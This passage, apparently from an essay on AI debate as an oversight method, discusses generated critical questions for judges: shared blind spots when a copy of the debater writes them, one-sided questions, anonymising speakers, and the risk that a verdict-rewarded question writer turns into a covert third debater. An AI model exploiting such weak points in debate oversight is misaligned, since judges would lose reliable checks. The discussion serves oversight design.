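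Calvo Figueras and Agerri left it to future research to find out whether generated questions improve people's critical thinking. Their benchmark would be a good source of material for testing this. Researchers could give people passages from it with useful questions, unhelpful questions or no questions, and add passages whose arguments experts had judged sound.

### Whom to trust with the questions

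It would be easiest to have another copy of the debaters' model write the questions, but it would probably overlook the same flaws. Suppose 100 arguments each contain a flaw and the opponent misses ten of them. A question writer that notices half of all flaws, independently of the opponent, would catch about five of those ten, while a copy of the opponent might catch none. In the code and logic debates, where the critic was a copy of the proposer, the critic erred mostly by approving wrong solutions and only rarely by inventing objections. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, although the problems may simply have been hard for any model.

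A question-writing model from a different developer, with different training, would be more likely to detect something new. Walton's lists of critical questions are another safeguard, because nobody wrote them for a particular debate. Neither safeguard helps with a flaw that every available model fails to detect and no list covers.

Generated questions can also favour one side. In one competition passage, the debate moderator Lester Holt accuses Donald Trump of having lied for years. The task was to test Holt's argument, but many systems wrote questions that challenged Trump instead. One team, Nompt, removed the speakers' names and wrote questions using only the main points it had extracted. It avoided this mistake in both Holt passages where other systems had made it, but 38.2% of its questions were useful, the lowest overall score.

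A debate organiser could hide the debaters' identities from the question writer and require the same number of questions for each side. One side's questions could still be harder, so the organiser could also swap the debaters' positions in some trials and see whether the verdicts change. If the question writer's reward depended on the verdict, training could turn it into a third debater that judges would tend to see as neutral.

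Even good, balanced questions leave the judge to decide what counts as an answer. *TRACE* uses Walton's schemes to determine which of his critical questions to ask, and adds a second classification, by type of reasoning, to determine what standard the answers must meet. For example, an argument from a correlation to a cause needs evidence that meets the standards of causal inference, not just a plausible story about the cause. *TRACE* is a design without performance results, but software for debate judges could adopt this idea by describing, with each question, the evidence that would settle it.
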